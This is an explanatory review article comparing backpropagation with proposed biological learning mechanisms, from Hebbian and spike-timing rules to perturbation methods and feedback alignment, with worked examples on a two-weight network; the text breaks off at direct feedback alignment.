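# Learning algorithms in brains compared with backpropagation

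## What backpropagation requires and what brains appear to lack

Backpropagation is the algorithm used to train almost every modern artificial neural network. For each connection in the network, it computes how a small change in that connection would alter the network's error. This shows which way to adjust all the connections at once. Brains also learn by changing connections, and must also find which ones to change and in which direction, but nobody knows how they do it. Since the late 1980s, neuroscientists and computer scientists have argued over whether the brain could run backpropagation, runs an approximation of it, or does something quite different.

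### Neurons, weights and loss

A neuron is a cell that receives signals on branching fibres called dendrites, combines them in its cell body, the soma, and sends spikes along another fibre, the axon. Spikes are brief, all-or-nothing electrical pulses. A synapse is the junction where one neuron's axon meets another neuron. A spike arriving there releases chemicals that make the receiving neuron more or less likely to spike. Synapses differ in strength, and most neuroscientists think lasting changes in strength are the main physical basis of learning. Most neurons in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, are pyramidal neurons. These are excitatory, meaning they make the neurons they connect to more likely to spike. They have short basal dendrites near the soma and one long upper branch, the apical dendrite, which receives much of the input from higher brain areas.

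Artificial networks keep very little of this. Most of them reduce the neuron to a point, as *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (Al Mubasher and Awad, 2026) describes. Such a unit multiplies each incoming signal by a number called a weight, which represents the strength of a synapse, then adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. The output is a single number, the unit's activity, which can be interpreted as a firing rate. Units are arranged in layers, and each layer feeds the next.

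Training needs a number, the loss, that measures how badly the network is doing, for instance how far its output is from the right answer, called the target. The gradient lists the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. For a given small step size, moving the weights in the direction opposite the gradient lowers the loss the most.

Much of the research on learning rules tests them on labelled images. MNIST contains 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and even simple methods do well on it. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each contain 60,000 tiny colour photographs, in 10 and 100 classes respectively. ImageNet, in its usual form, has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, and many learning rules that work on MNIST do poorly on it.

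Credit assignment means working out how each connection in a network should change to improve the network's performance. In *The brain as a blueprint*, Etter (2025) compares it to deciding which moves in a game of chess did most to win or lose it. A crude method is to change one connection's weight slightly, run the network again, see whether the loss fell, restore the weight and go on to the next. With a million weights, this takes a million runs for a single step. Backpropagation gets the same information from one forward pass and one backward pass.

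### Deriving the algorithm

Take three units in successive layers, where unit j feeds unit i and unit i feeds unit k. Write a for a unit's activity, wᵢⱼ for the weight of the connection from j to i, z for a unit's summed input and f for the nonlinear function. On the forward pass each unit computes

zᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ aⱼ  and  aᵢ = f(zᵢ)

and the activities of the last layer are the network's output. (Real networks also add a constant to each sum, which changes nothing below.)

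Now define the error of unit i, δᵢ, as the slope of the loss with respect to zᵢ: the rate at which the loss rises as unit i receives more input. A small increase in wᵢⱼ raises zᵢ by aⱼ times that increase, so the slope of the loss for that weight is

∂L/∂wᵢⱼ = δᵢ aⱼ

Backpropagation changes each weight in proportion to the product of the sending unit's activity and the receiving unit's error, δᵢ. A synapse could compute this change locally if δᵢ were present at the receiving neuron, so the difficulty is getting δᵢ there.

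For an output unit that passes on its summed input unchanged, with half the squared difference between output y and target t as the loss, the error is simply y − t. A hidden unit, one that lies between input and output, has no target of its own. It affects the loss only through the units it feeds. A small rise in zᵢ raises aᵢ in proportion to f′(zᵢ), the slope of the nonlinear function at that point. The rise in aᵢ raises each zₖ in proportion to wₖᵢ, and each zₖ moves the loss in proportion to δₖ. Multiplying along each route and adding up the routes gives

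δᵢ = f′(zᵢ) Σₖ wₖᵢ δₖ

For a whole layer ℓ at once, the same equation reads

δ(ℓ) = f′(z(ℓ)) ⊙ W(ℓ+1)ᵀ δ(ℓ+1)

Here W(ℓ+1) is the table of weights leading from layer ℓ to the next, and ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. The raised T swaps the table's rows and columns, so that the same weights carry signals backward. The algorithm starts from the output errors, applies this equation layer by layer back to the input, and then changes each weight by a small multiple of −δᵢaⱼ.

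Several people worked out versions of backpropagation in the 1970s and 1980s, and a 1986 article by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it popular. Al Mubasher and Awad, who surveyed many kinds of network, find that the largest trained systems still depend on backpropagation or close relatives of it. They attribute this partly to hardware, because mainstream chips are best at dense, batched arithmetic, which suits backpropagation but not sparse local updates. Since the brain has different hardware, backpropagation's dominance in engineering is weak evidence about what a brain would do.

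### A chain of two weights

The smallest network with a hidden unit is a chain of one input, one hidden unit and one output, with no nonlinearity. If the input is 1, the first weight w₁ is 0.5 and the second weight w₂ is 2, then the hidden activity is 0.5 and the output is 1. For a target of 2, the loss is ½(1 − 2)² = 0.5 and the output error is 1 − 2 = −1.

The slope for w₂ is the output error times the hidden activity, −1 × 0.5 = −0.5. The slope for w₁ is the output error times w₂ times the input, −1 × 2 × 1 = −2. Both slopes are negative, so both weights should grow, and w₁ should grow four times as much as w₂. Subtracting one tenth of each slope from its weight raises w₁ to 0.7 and w₂ to 2.05. The output rises to 1.435 and the loss falls from 0.5 to about 0.16.

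The synapse that holds w₁ sits between the input and the hidden unit. It has access to the input and the hidden activity, and some broadcast signal might even bring it the output error, but these don't determine whether w₁ should go up or down. If the weights had been −0.5 and −2, the input, output and output error would all be the same as before, but the slope for w₁ would be +2, so the weight should go down. The hidden activity would have been −0.5 instead of 0.5, but that difference reflects only w₁ and carries no information about w₂. Computing the change to w₁ requires w₂, which belongs to a different synapse on a different cell.

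### The biological objections

Doubts soon followed the 1986 article. Grossberg (1987), in *Competitive Learning*, compared backpropagation with several other models of learning, including his own adaptive resonance theory. Crick (1989), reviewing the field for *Nature* in *The recent excitement about neural networks*, called most of the new networks "unrealistic in important respects". The complaints have since become a fairly standard list, which Scardecchia (2025) measures against four requirements in *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics*, a master's thesis with a review of the field. Each neuron should compute only from its neighbours' states and the synapses that join them. Each synapse should change according to the activity on its two sides, plus perhaps one global signal. Outside control should be minimal, and the wiring should match what anatomists find.

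The best-known problem is weight transport. Backpropagation needs the backward path to use the same connection strengths as the forward path, and no known biological process copies them. Grossberg (2020), in *A Path Toward Explainable AI and Autonomous Adaptive Intelligence*, argues that the circuit computes the error in one location while the weights that must change are in another, with no pathway by which the error could naturally reach them. Spikes normally travel one way along an axon, so an error would have to come back through other neurons with their own synapses. Those synapses would have to match the forward ones and keep matching them as learning changed both. The cortex does contain more two-way connections than chance would produce, but Scardecchia notes that they are not always present, and that the two directions do not match precisely in strength or even in sign.

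Backward weights that match the forward weights only in sign can still give a hidden unit the wrong error. Suppose a hidden unit feeds two outputs through weights 3 and −1, and the output errors are −1 and −2. The hidden error is 3 × (−1) + (−1) × (−2) = −1. With backward weights of 1 and −1, the sum is −1 + 2 = +1, and every weight into that unit moves the wrong way. Weight transport is still an objection to exact backpropagation in brains. But networks can learn some tasks even with fixed random feedback weights, which weakens the assumption that learning needs exact copies of the forward weights.

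The error signal might instead return along the same axon. In 1997 the neuroscientist Mu-ming Poo and his colleagues found that a lasting change at one set of synapses spread backward, and also sideways to other synapses on and from the same neuron. According to Newswise (1997), they deliberately named the effect "back propagation", and Poo thought it might supply part of the mechanism for the algorithm. The resemblance is loose, because the effect spreads a change in strength that has already happened. Backpropagation requires a new error value for each example, positive or negative, that sums the errors of all the downstream cells, each multiplied by its connecting weight.

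Errors in backpropagation can also be positive or negative, but a neuron cannot fire a negative number of spikes. The most influential answer to this problem comes from Lillicrap, Santoro, Hinton and colleagues (2020), who propose in *Backpropagation and the brain* that the brain sends no separate error signals. Instead, feedback changes the activity of neurons in earlier layers, and that change is the error. Because activity can fall as well as rise, the change can represent errors of either sign. Another mismatch is that a unit in an artificial network can excite some of its targets and inhibit others, whereas biological neurons generally do one or the other, a pattern known as Dale's principle. This mismatch looks minor, since Etter reports that networks that obey Dale's principle can train as efficiently as ordinary ones if inhibition centres and standardizes the excitatory signals.

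Their scheme also deals with the derivative f′(z), which looks biologically awkward because each neuron would seem to have to compute the slope of its own response and multiply by it. After the forward pass, something nudges the network's output slightly towards the target. Backward connections carry the nudged output to the layer below, where it slightly changes each neuron's input. The neuron responds to this extra input as it would to any other, so its output changes a lot if it is on a steep part of its response curve and hardly at all if it is on a flat part. To a first approximation, the change in its output is the extra input times the slope, which is the multiplication that backpropagation prescribes. Each synapse then changes in proportion to the sending neuron's activity times the change in the receiving neuron's output.

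In the two-weight chain, nudging the output one tenth of the way to the target raises it by 0.1. A backward connection of strength 2 turns this into an increase of 0.2 in the hidden unit. The rule then changes w₁ by 1 × 0.2 = 0.2 and w₂ by 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, the same steps that the gradient gave. This result depends on two assumptions. The first is that the backward weights equal the forward ones, so the scheme still requires weight transport. The second, made by Lillicrap and colleagues, is that the feedback before any nudge exactly reproduces the lower layer's activity. The chain violates the second assumption, since feedback of 2 × 1 would drive the hidden unit to 2 instead of 0.5, so only the increments in this example follow the scheme.

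Spikes raise a similar worry about precision, because a spike is all or nothing while the derivation assumes smooth quantities. Lillicrap and colleagues reply that a synapse could estimate the change in the receiving neuron's underlying firing rate by comparing that neuron's spiking just before and just after a spike arrives from the sending cell. Any single estimate would be very noisy. But engineers already train networks with gradients from small random samples of data, and that procedure tolerates a lot of noise as long as the estimates are unbiased, meaning that they average out to the right answer. This considerably weakens the objection about derivatives, but it doesn't address errors that are wrong in the same direction every time, which mismatched feedback weights can produce.

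The activity-difference scheme depends on timing even more than standard backpropagation, which already needs one phase in which activity flows forward and another in which errors flow back. Scardecchia contrasts this with a cortex that runs continuously and without a common clock, and Etter adds that engineers separate training from use in a way that brains probably do not. If the error is a difference between two states of activity, the synapse must compare the states in the right order. In the chain, the hidden unit goes up by 0.2 when the nudge arrives and down by 0.2 when it ends, so a synapse that responded to every change would add 0.2 to w₁ and then subtract it again. Some mechanism has to switch plasticity on for one transition and off for the other, or keep the two kinds of signal apart inside the cell, as some theories do by assigning the feedback to the apical dendrite. This is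 a serious objection to the scheme, and much of the work on alternatives is an attempt to remove it.

Because backpropagation runs forward and then backward, it has to store activity and delay learning. The slope for a weight is δᵢaⱼ, the receiving unit's error times the sending unit's activity, and the error arrives after the activity. In a network of ten layers, a signal takes ten steps to reach the output, and its error takes nine more to return to the first hidden layer. If a new image entered at every step, nineteen others would have followed the first by then, and the first layer would need to have kept the activity that each one caused. No layer can change until all the layers above it have finished. The burden is small for one still picture shown long enough for activity to settle, and an eligibility trace (a temporary mark of recent activity at a synapse that a later signal can turn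 into a lasting change) could bridge a short gap. Input that changes over time is harder to handle. Lillicrap and colleagues concede that the version of backpropagation for sequences, which has to remember activity at many past moments, is much harder to see in the cortex.

Finally, backpropagation needs a target output, and it is not obvious where a brain would get one. Grossberg points out that classical backpropagation needs a teacher to provide the correct output on every learning trial, and a great many trials because each step must be small. Hinton told Axios in 2017 that he was suspicious of the algorithm as an account of the brain, partly because "we clearly don't need all the labeled data". This objection is now much weaker, because backpropagation requires a target but not a human label, and the target can come from the data. A network can learn to predict one part of an input from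 the rest, one sense from another, or the next moment from the present one. Lillicrap and colleagues note that the strongest methods for learning without labels use backpropagation. An animal gets such targets constantly by observing what happens next. Its brain would still need circuits to compare the prediction with the outcome, and a way to send the error to the synapses responsible.

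## Local synaptic rules and reward signals

Besides a target, a brain needs a way for each synapse to turn the signals that reach it into a change of strength. Experimenters have been measuring how synapses do this since 1973, when Timothy Bliss and Terje Lømo discovered long-term potentiation, a lasting strengthening of a synapse through use. A lasting weakening is called depression. Theorists have condensed the measurements into rules that are mostly local, meaning that a synapse changes using only signals available at that synapse. It is easy to imagine living tissue following local rules, but much less clear how much they can help a network with hidden units learn.

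### Hebbian learning and its instability

The Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb proposed in 1949 that when one cell repeatedly helps to make another fire, a change in one or both cells makes the first more effective at firing the second. The simplest formula for this is

Δw = η x y

where x is the activity of the sending (presynaptic) neuron, y is the activity of the receiving (postsynaptic) neuron and η is a small learning rate.

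The formula is unstable because a stronger synapse makes the receiving neuron more active, which strengthens the synapse further. For a neuron with a single input, y = wx, so with x = 1 and η = 0.1 each presentation raises the weight by 10%. After 50 presentations, the weight is about 117 times its starting value. With many inputs, the weights also grow without limit, but they grow fastest along the pattern in which the inputs vary together most, so the neuron does learn something about its inputs.

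The Finnish computer scientist Erkki Oja added a decay term in 1982:

Δw = η y (x − y w)

The second part shrinks the weight in proportion to the square of the neuron's activity. In the single-input example the change becomes 0.1 × w(1 − w²), which is zero once w reaches 1. With many inputs, the squares of the weights eventually sum to 1, and the weights keep the pattern that plain Hebbian learning would have found. The correction is still local because it uses only the two activities and the synapse's strength.

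Elie Bienenstock, Leon Cooper and Paul Munro took a different route in the same year. In their rule, known as BCM, the direction of change depends on how active the receiving neuron is:

Δw = η x y (y − θ)

When a neuron's activity y is above the threshold θ, its active synapses strengthen, and when y is below θ, they weaken. The threshold follows the recent average of y², so it changes proportionally more than the activity does. If activity stays at 2, the threshold rises to 4 and the active synapses weaken. If activity stays at 0.5, the threshold falls to 0.25 and they strengthen. Under a constant input, activity settles at 1. When several inputs alternate, the neuron tends to become selective, responding strongly to a few of them and weakly to the rest.

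These corrections stabilize learning, but they don't depend on whether the network's output is good. In the earlier two-weight chain, plain Hebbian learning raises w₁ by the same amount whether the target is 2 or 0, although w₁ should increase in the first case and decrease in the second. Oja's rule and BCM also don't take the target into account.

### Spike timing

Hebb's proposal implies that the sending cell must fire first, since it cannot help to cause a spike that has already happened. Even so, for more than 20 years after 1973 researchers did not separate the effect of the synaptic input from that of the receiving cell's spikes, according to *Non-Hebbian spike-timing-dependent plasticity in cerebellar circuits*. The best-known measurements come from Bi and Poo's *Synaptic Modifications in Cultured Hippocampal Neurons* (1998). They controlled when the two cells at a synapse spiked,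 using cultured cells from the rat hippocampus, a brain structure essential for forming memories of events. If the receiving cell spiked repeatedly within 20 milliseconds after the input arrived, the synapse strengthened persistently (potentiation). If it spiked within 20 milliseconds before the input, the synapse weakened (depression). In such cultures, a difference in spike timing of less than 5 milliseconds separates the greatest depression from the greatest potentiation, and spikes more than 50 milliseconds apart have essentially no effect.

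Modellers usually describe this curve, known as spike-timing-dependent plasticity, with two exponentials. If Δt is the time of the receiving cell's spike minus the time of the input, then

Δw = A₊ exp(−Δt/τ₊)  when Δt > 0

Δw = −A₋ exp(Δt/τ₋)  when Δt < 0

Here A₊ and A₋ set the largest possible changes, and τ₊ and τ₋ set how quickly the effect fades as the spikes move apart. *Synchronization and Inter-Layer Interactions of Noise-Driven Neural Networks* uses 17 milliseconds for potentiation and 34 for depression and credits both values to Bi and Poo. Potentiation is then about 56% of its maximum at an interval of 10 milliseconds and about 5% at 50 milliseconds. Depression fades more slowly, so if A₊ and A₋ are equal, an input whose spikes are unrelated to the receiving cell's spikes gets twice as much depression as potentiation and gradually loses strength.

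It is doubtful whether this curve describes a living brain. Strengthening and weakening both depend on calcium entering the receiving cell, so the concentration of calcium outside the cell strongly affects the result. *A calcium-based plasticity model for predicting long-term potentiation and depression* gives that concentration as 1 to 1.3 millimolar in the living brain, against 2 or more in typical laboratory preparations. The original curve came from cultures at room temperature with high calcium. *A stochastic model of hippocampal synaptic plasticity with geometrical readout* describes a later experiment in slices of hippocampus that could not reproduce the curve at natural concentrations. Below 1.8 millimolar, the same kind of pairing produced either no change or only depression, and the two-sided curve appeared only above 2.5. Inglebert and Debanne (2021) review this problem in *Calcium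 and Spike Timing-Dependent Plasticity* and consider it still unclear whether rules measured in a dish apply in the intact animal.

Another concern is that the experiments use a regular rhythm, while neurons in a behaving animal fire irregularly and in bursts. Dembitskaya, Valtcheva and colleagues (2026), in *Irregular and bursty neuronal firing extend spike-timing dependent plasticity window*, studied this in slices of rat striatum, a region that receives input from the cortex and helps select actions. The curve at these synapses is the reverse of Bi and Poo's. With 100 pairings at a steady one per second, a spike about 13 milliseconds before the input raised the synapse's strength to 131% of its starting value, and a spike 23 milliseconds after the input lowered it to 74%. Spikes about 50 milliseconds before the input or 40 after had no effect.

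Then they kept the average rate but delivered the pairings at random times. A spike 51 milliseconds before the input now strengthened the synapse to 127%, and a spike 32 milliseconds after it no longer caused depression. With steady pairings at ten per second, the synapse strengthened whichever cell fired first. They attribute the strengthening to calcium that lingers after each pairing, with a decay time of 67 milliseconds in their fitted model, so pairings that fall close together add up and cross the threshold for potentiation. The timing curve therefore seems to show only part of a rule that depends on calcium, firing rate and timing together. Even with irregular pairings, at one per second, spikes roughly 200 milliseconds apart did not change the synapse.

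### Eligibility traces and a third factor

Behaviour often works on longer timescales. A rat that presses a lever may get food a second later, long after the spikes that led to the press. Three-factor rules handle the delay by splitting learning into two steps. Activity on both sides of the synapse first leaves an eligibility trace, e, which fades with a time constant τ:

τ de/dt = −e + (presynaptic activity × postsynaptic activity)

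A later signal M, the third factor, then turns what remains of the trace into a lasting change:

dw/dt = η M e

If τ is one second, about 14% of the trace remains when a reward arrives two seconds after the activity. If M is the reward received minus the reward expected, it can be negative, and with the same trace the synapse then weakens.

The usual candidate for M is a chemical such as dopamine, which reaches many neurons at once. Experiments in slices of striatum support the basic idea, where dopamine promotes the strengthening of a recently active synapse only if it arrives within a second or two. Dopamine here is a scalar teaching signal, the same for every neuron that receives it. *Brain-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (Ororbia, 2023), a survey, classifies learning rules by the origin of the signals that drive them and separates explicit signals like this one from the implicit signals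 in two-factor Hebbian learning.

A scalar signal can indicate that things went better than expected, but not whether a particular synapse helped. Every synapse with a trace receives the same signal, including those that were active by coincidence. Etter thinks such global signals are probably not the main driver of credit assignment, though they might gate synaptic changes and set their sign. Simulations give this view some support. Yamada, Grillotti and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusing Blame*, note that rules of this type have solved decision-making tasks and bridged delays before a reward, but that nobody has shown them working in deep networks on standard tests of continuous control, such as making a simulated robot walk. Some later rules, such as e-prop for spiking networks, keep the eligibility trace but replace the scalar with a signal specific to each neuron.

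### Plasticity over seconds in the hippocampus

In 2017 Katie Bittner, Jeffrey Magee and their colleagues described a form of plasticity that spans seconds and needs very few repetitions. They studied area CA1 of the mouse hippocampus, where many neurons are place cells, which fire when the animal is in a particular location, called the cell's place field. The dendrites of CA1 neurons occasionally produce a plateau potential, a rise in voltage that lasts far longer than a spike. After one or a few plateaus, a previously silent neuron could acquire a place field near where the animal had been when they occurred.

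The change occurred at synapses that had been active up to a few seconds before or after the plateau, even if their activity had not made the neuron fire, so this process, called behavioral timescale synaptic plasticity, fits Hebb's proposal poorly. The window is longer for inputs before the plateau than for inputs after it. If a mouse runs at 25 centimetres per second, an input active two seconds before the plateau marks a place 50 centimetres back along the track. On the next lap the neuron therefore begins to fire before the animal reaches the spot where the plateau occurred, which makes its activity partly predictive.

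Magee's group later found that a plateau can also weaken synapses. Inputs that are already strong tend to lose strength, so a plateau at a new location can move an existing place field instead of adding a second one. The group also found that input from the entorhinal cortex, which connects the hippocampus with the rest of the cortex, helps determine where new fields form. The plateau therefore looks like a teaching signal generated inside a single cell, which is more specific than a wave of dopamine. This work is also strong evidence that synapses can retain a trace of their activity for seconds. But the evidence comes mainly from the hippocampus, which specializes in learning from single events, and the neocortex may work differently.

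### Different rules within one neuron

All the formulas so far assume that a neuron applies one rule to all of its synapses. Wright, Hedrick and Komiyama (2025), in *Distinct synaptic plasticity rules operate across dendritic compartments in vivo during learning*, tested this by imaging individual synapses in the motor cortex of mice learning a movement. They followed pyramidal neurons in layer 2/3, near the surface of the cortex. On the basal dendrites, the synapses that strengthened were those active at the same time as the neuron's own spikes, roughly as Hebb would have predicted. On the apical dendrites, synapses tended to strengthen if they were active at the same time as neighbouring synapses.

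The experimenters then blocked the neurons' spikes. This reduced strengthening on the basal dendrites but not on the apical dendrites, so spiking helps cause basal strengthening and is not merely correlated with it. A single equation containing the neuron's output y cannot describe both sets of synapses, because the apical ones do not appear to depend on y. Since apical dendrites receive much of the feedback from higher areas, a rule without y could let a neuron learn which feedback signals belong together, regardless of its own firing.

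The experiment shows which synapses strengthen and which signals they depend on, but not whether those changes are what improves the movement. Senior author Takaki Komiyama therefore went further than the data when he told UC San Diego Today, in *Groundbreaking Study Uncovers How Our Brain Learns*, that the discovery "fundamentally changes" the understanding of how the brain solves credit assignment.

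### Learning from one reward by random perturbation

A single broadcast number can in principle deliver the gradient to every synapse, provided that the network experiments on itself. The simplest version is weight perturbation. The network runs once normally and once with a small random amount added to every weight at the same time, and each weight then moves according to how the loss changed:

Δwᵢ = −η ξᵢ [L(w + σξ) − L(w)] / σ

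Here ξᵢ is the random number drawn for weight i, with mean 0 and variance 1, and σ is a small scale factor. Each weight moves in the direction of its perturbation if the loss fell and in the opposite direction if the loss rose. Each synapse needs only its own perturbation and the broadcast change in loss, so the rule requires no backward pathway and therefore no weight transport.

To see why this works on average, write gⱼ for the slope of the loss with respect to weight j. For small σ, the change in loss divided by σ is the sum of gⱼξⱼ over all the weights. Multiplying by ξᵢ gives

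Σⱼ gⱼ ξⱼ ξᵢ

The product ξⱼξᵢ averages zero when i and j are different weights and one when they are the same. The estimate averaged over many trials therefore approaches gᵢ, the same gradient that backpropagation computes. On any one trial, though, the estimate also contains the effects of all the other weights' perturbations.

Each estimate is noisy because it points along the random direction ξ or directly against it, whichever lowers the loss. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 when they coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. With N weights, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/√N with the gradient, which is 0.01 for 10,000 weights. Averaging K independent trials raises the cosine to about √(K/(K + N)), which for the same 10,000 weights is about 0.1 after 100 trials and 0.7 after 10,000.

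This noise slows learning greatly. If the loss is bowl-shaped and curves equally in all N directions, one exact gradient step of the right length reaches the bottom. With weight perturbation, the random sideways movement raises the loss unless η is about N times smaller. At the best η, each step achieves about 1/N of the improvement of an exact step, so a network with 10,000 weights needs on the order of 10,000 times as many steps.

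Node perturbation reduces the noise by perturbing neurons instead of weights. It adds a random amount σξᵢ to the summed input of each unit i and changes the weight from unit j to unit i by

Δwᵢⱼ = −η ξᵢ aⱼ (L′ − L) / σ

where L′ is the loss with the perturbation and aⱼ is the sending unit's activity. This is a three-factor rule. The product ξᵢaⱼ serves as the eligibility trace, and the change in loss is the broadcast signal. Since the sending activity is already present at the synapse, the only thing left to estimate is one error per unit. For a single example, a layer of 100 units with 100 inputs each has 10,000 weights but only 100 errors, and the typical cosine rises from 0.01 to 0.1. The advantage shrinks when a task unfolds over time, because each unit then needs fresh noise at every moment. Over 200 time steps, the 100 units require 20,000 random numbers, more than there are weights.

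Perturbation is tolerable when only a few quantities matter. A layer that directly controls a few outputs needs only a few noise values under node perturbation. Weight perturbation is also less slow than its cosine suggests if the loss depends on only k of the N directions. Movement in the other directions is wasted but, to a first approximation, harmless, so the slowdown is about k instead of N. Many movements may depend on only a few quantities in this way. *Cerebellar learning using perturbations* (2018) proposes that the cerebellum, which fine-tunes movement, uses spontaneous spikes as its perturbations and learns from the change in error that follows. The theory predicts plasticity close to the opposite of what textbooks report for one of the cerebellum's main synapses. Experiments supported this prediction in mouse slices with calcium lowered towards natural levels and inhibition left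 intact, which is a further reason for caution about rules measured under standard laboratory conditions.

Engineers use weight perturbation under the name "evolution strategies". They make many copies of a network with different random changes, score each copy and move the weights towards the better-scoring ones. Yamada and colleagues note that the method scales poorly with the number of parameters. They compared it with their own learning rule for controlling three simulated robots, and their rule did significantly better on two of them.

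It is therefore surprising that evolution strategies can fine-tune large language models. In 2025 Xin Qiu and colleagues at Cognizant AI Lab used them to fine-tune all the weights of models with billions of parameters, and reported better results than reinforcement learning, the usual method, on a number-puzzle task. With a billion weights, even a thousand perturbed copies should give a cosine of only about 0.001. The method probably works because a pretrained model already has most of the skills required, so a useful adjustment may depend on relatively few directions. If so, the result is weak evidence about learning from scratch, which is the harder problem for an infant brain.

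### Local rules that build their own teaching circuit

A network can avoid much of this noise by broadcasting the output errors themselves. Yamada and colleagues give each hidden unit one component of the output error, so in a network with ten output classes, every tenth unit receives the error for the same class. Each weight changes in proportion to the product of the sending unit's activity, the slope of the receiving unit's response and that error. Their network, which obeys Dale's principle, reached 96.7% accuracy on MNIST and 61.7% on CIFAR-10. A network without that constraint, trained by sending errors to the hidden layers through fixed random connections, reached 97.6% and 69.1%. The experimenters assigned units to classes arbitrarily and in advance.

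More precise signals need more precise wiring. Liao, Ziyin and colleagues (2024) propose in *How Biological Synapses Self-Assemble Gradient Learning* that local rules build this wiring. PNAS published the study in October 2026. In MIT's account of the work, *How artificial neural networks build their own learning machinery* (Michalowski, 2026), Qianli Liao gives the reason for the approach: "The brain doesn't have an external designer or architect."

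Their network has two streams of neurons. The ascending stream carries the input to the output, as in an ordinary network, and the descending stream carries the output error back down. At each level, cross-connections run between the streams in both directions. They don't make the neurons they reach fire, but only deliver signals that guide learning. All the connections start out random, and the two streams can have different numbers of neurons, so no neuron starts with a partner in the other stream. Every connection follows a rule of the same form:

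Δw = η × (signal at the receiving neuron) × (sending activity) − γw

For a forward weight, the rule uses the signal that reaches the receiving neuron from the descending stream. It excludes the neuron's own response to its forward input, since including that would only strengthen whatever was already strong. The last term is a decay that weakens unused synapses.

The decay also aligns the cross-connections. When a connection from an ascending neuron to a descending one and the matching connection in the opposite direction have equal learning rates, each grows by the same product of the two neurons' activities and loses the fraction γ of its own strength at every step. The equal growth cancels out, so the difference between them shrinks by the fraction γ at every step. With γ = 0.01, about 37% of it remains after 100 steps. Liao and colleagues prove this for any random starting point. Their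 best-performing networks may not have had equal rates, because the connections from the descending to the ascending stream needed the highest learning rates of all, usually four times that of the forward weights.

For learning to be useful, the descending route as a whole must also carry errors as backpropagation would. If it does, the change in each forward weight matrix is the backpropagation step multiplied by a matrix that the network has learned, minus the decay. This matrix can shrink the step in some directions but cannot reverse it. Liao and colleagues observed this second kind of alignment in successful runs but did not prove that the rules produce it. They also show a network with four hidden layers in which learning diverged. Huh (2026) explains in *The Self-Assembling Brain*, a commentary on the study, that small mismatches compound as the error travels down through the layers.

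The network scored higher than backpropagation on six of seven image datasets, including CIFAR-10 (51.91% against 50.36%) and MNIST (98.85% against 98.44%). On the seventh, a set of chest images, it was 0.05 percentage points behind. These are small, fully connected networks, and about 50% is low accuracy for CIFAR-10, so the result shows parity with backpropagation only at a modest scale. In control experiments, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 40%, no better than that of a linear model, when only the forward weights could change. It rose to roughly 46% when the connections from the descending to the ascending stream could change as well, and the network matched backpropagation only when all four kinds of connection could change. The network performed best when the descending pathway had five to eight times as many connections as the ascending one. Feedback connections also greatly outnumber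 forward ones in some sensory pathways of real brains.

The network is still given the output error directly, and its designers build in the two separate streams, although Liao and colleagues report companion work in which a randomly connected pool of neurons develops a similar learning circuit without them. Huh's main biological objection is to the cross-connections, because nobody has yet identified cortical synapses that deliver a teaching signal without contributing to the neuron's ordinary activity. The network also finishes processing each still image before any error flows back. Liao and colleagues suggest that eligibility traces could bridge the gap between the two phases, but have not yet built a version that runs in continuous time.

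## Sending errors or targets back through separate connections

In the self-assembling network, the feedback connections have to learn along with the forward ones. Feedback connections with fixed random strengths are much simpler and also work on small tasks. Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2016) sent errors back through such connections in *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning*, and the network learned because its forward weights adapted to the feedback.

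### Feedback alignment

Backpropagation finds the error of a hidden unit i by multiplying each downstream error δₖ by the forward weight wₖᵢ. Feedback alignment puts a fixed random number bᵢₖ in place of the weight:

δᵢ = f′(zᵢ) Σₖ bᵢₖ δₖ

The rest of the algorithm stays the same. The backward path needs no information about the forward weights, so there is no weight transport. It is not obvious why this should work, since a random weight will have the wrong sign about half the time.

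The two-weight chain shows what happens. The input is 1, w₁ is 0.5, w₂ is 2 and the target is 2. Suppose that the feedback weight b is −0.5, which has the opposite sign to w₂. If y is the output, the two weights change by

Δw₁ = −η b (y − 2)  and  Δw₂ = −η w₁ (y − 2)

The output starts at 1, which is too low, so w₁ ought to rise. Because b is negative, it falls instead and the loss goes up. But w₂ is changing too. Dividing the second equation by the first gives Δw₂ = (w₁/b) Δw₁ = −2w₁Δw₁. For small steps, 2w₁Δw₁ is the change in w₁², so w₂ + w₁² stays at its starting value of 2 + 0.25 = 2.25 throughout. Knowing w₁ is therefore enough to work out everything else:

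| w₁ | w₂ | Output | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 2.25 | 0 | 2 |
| −0.87 | 1.5 | −1.30 | 5.44 |
| −1.5 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| −1.83 | −1.09 | 2 | 0 |

Once w₁ is negative, the hidden activity is too, so the ordinary learning rule for the output weight pushes w₂ down. The loss peaks and begins to fall while w₂ is still positive, because changes in w₂ now reduce it more than changes in w₁ increase it. By the end, b's effect on w₁ has given w₂ the same sign as b, so the feedback now has the right sign. In this chain the same thing happens for any nonzero b and any target, because w₁ keeps moving in one direction until the output reaches the target.

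In larger networks the feedback doesn't need to match backpropagation exactly, because a small step still lowers the loss if it points within 90° of the direction of steepest descent. Lillicrap and colleagues measured the angle between the teaching signal from random feedback and the one from backpropagation in a linear network with 30 inputs, 20 hidden units and 10 outputs. The angle began near 90°, as expected for random directions, and soon shrank, but never reached zero. The loss still fell as quickly as with backpropagation, and much faster than with node perturbation. The researchers also trained a network in stages, changing only the first layer of weights, then only the second, then the first again. Learning in the first layer became effective only in the last stage, after the feedback had influenced the second layer's weights.

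Lillicrap and colleagues' network misread 2.1% of the MNIST test digits, against 2.4% for backpropagation, even though they had tuned the settings for backpropagation. A larger version had three hidden layers of 1,500 units that spiked at random. It saw each image for five time steps, with no pause between images, while activity and errors flowed at the same time. It reached 1.8% error, which shows that learning from errors sent through separate connections does not always need separate forward and backward phases. This is easy in the model because feedback alters plasticity without altering activity. Lillicrap and colleagues think that feedback in real circuits probably affects both.

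### Sending the error directly to every layer

Feedback alignment still passes errors down one layer at a time. Nøkland (2016), in *Direct Feedback Alignment Provides Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, removed the relay. Every hidden layer receives the output error e through its own fixed random matrix B(ℓ):

δ(ℓ) = f′(z(ℓ)) ⊙ B(ℓ) e

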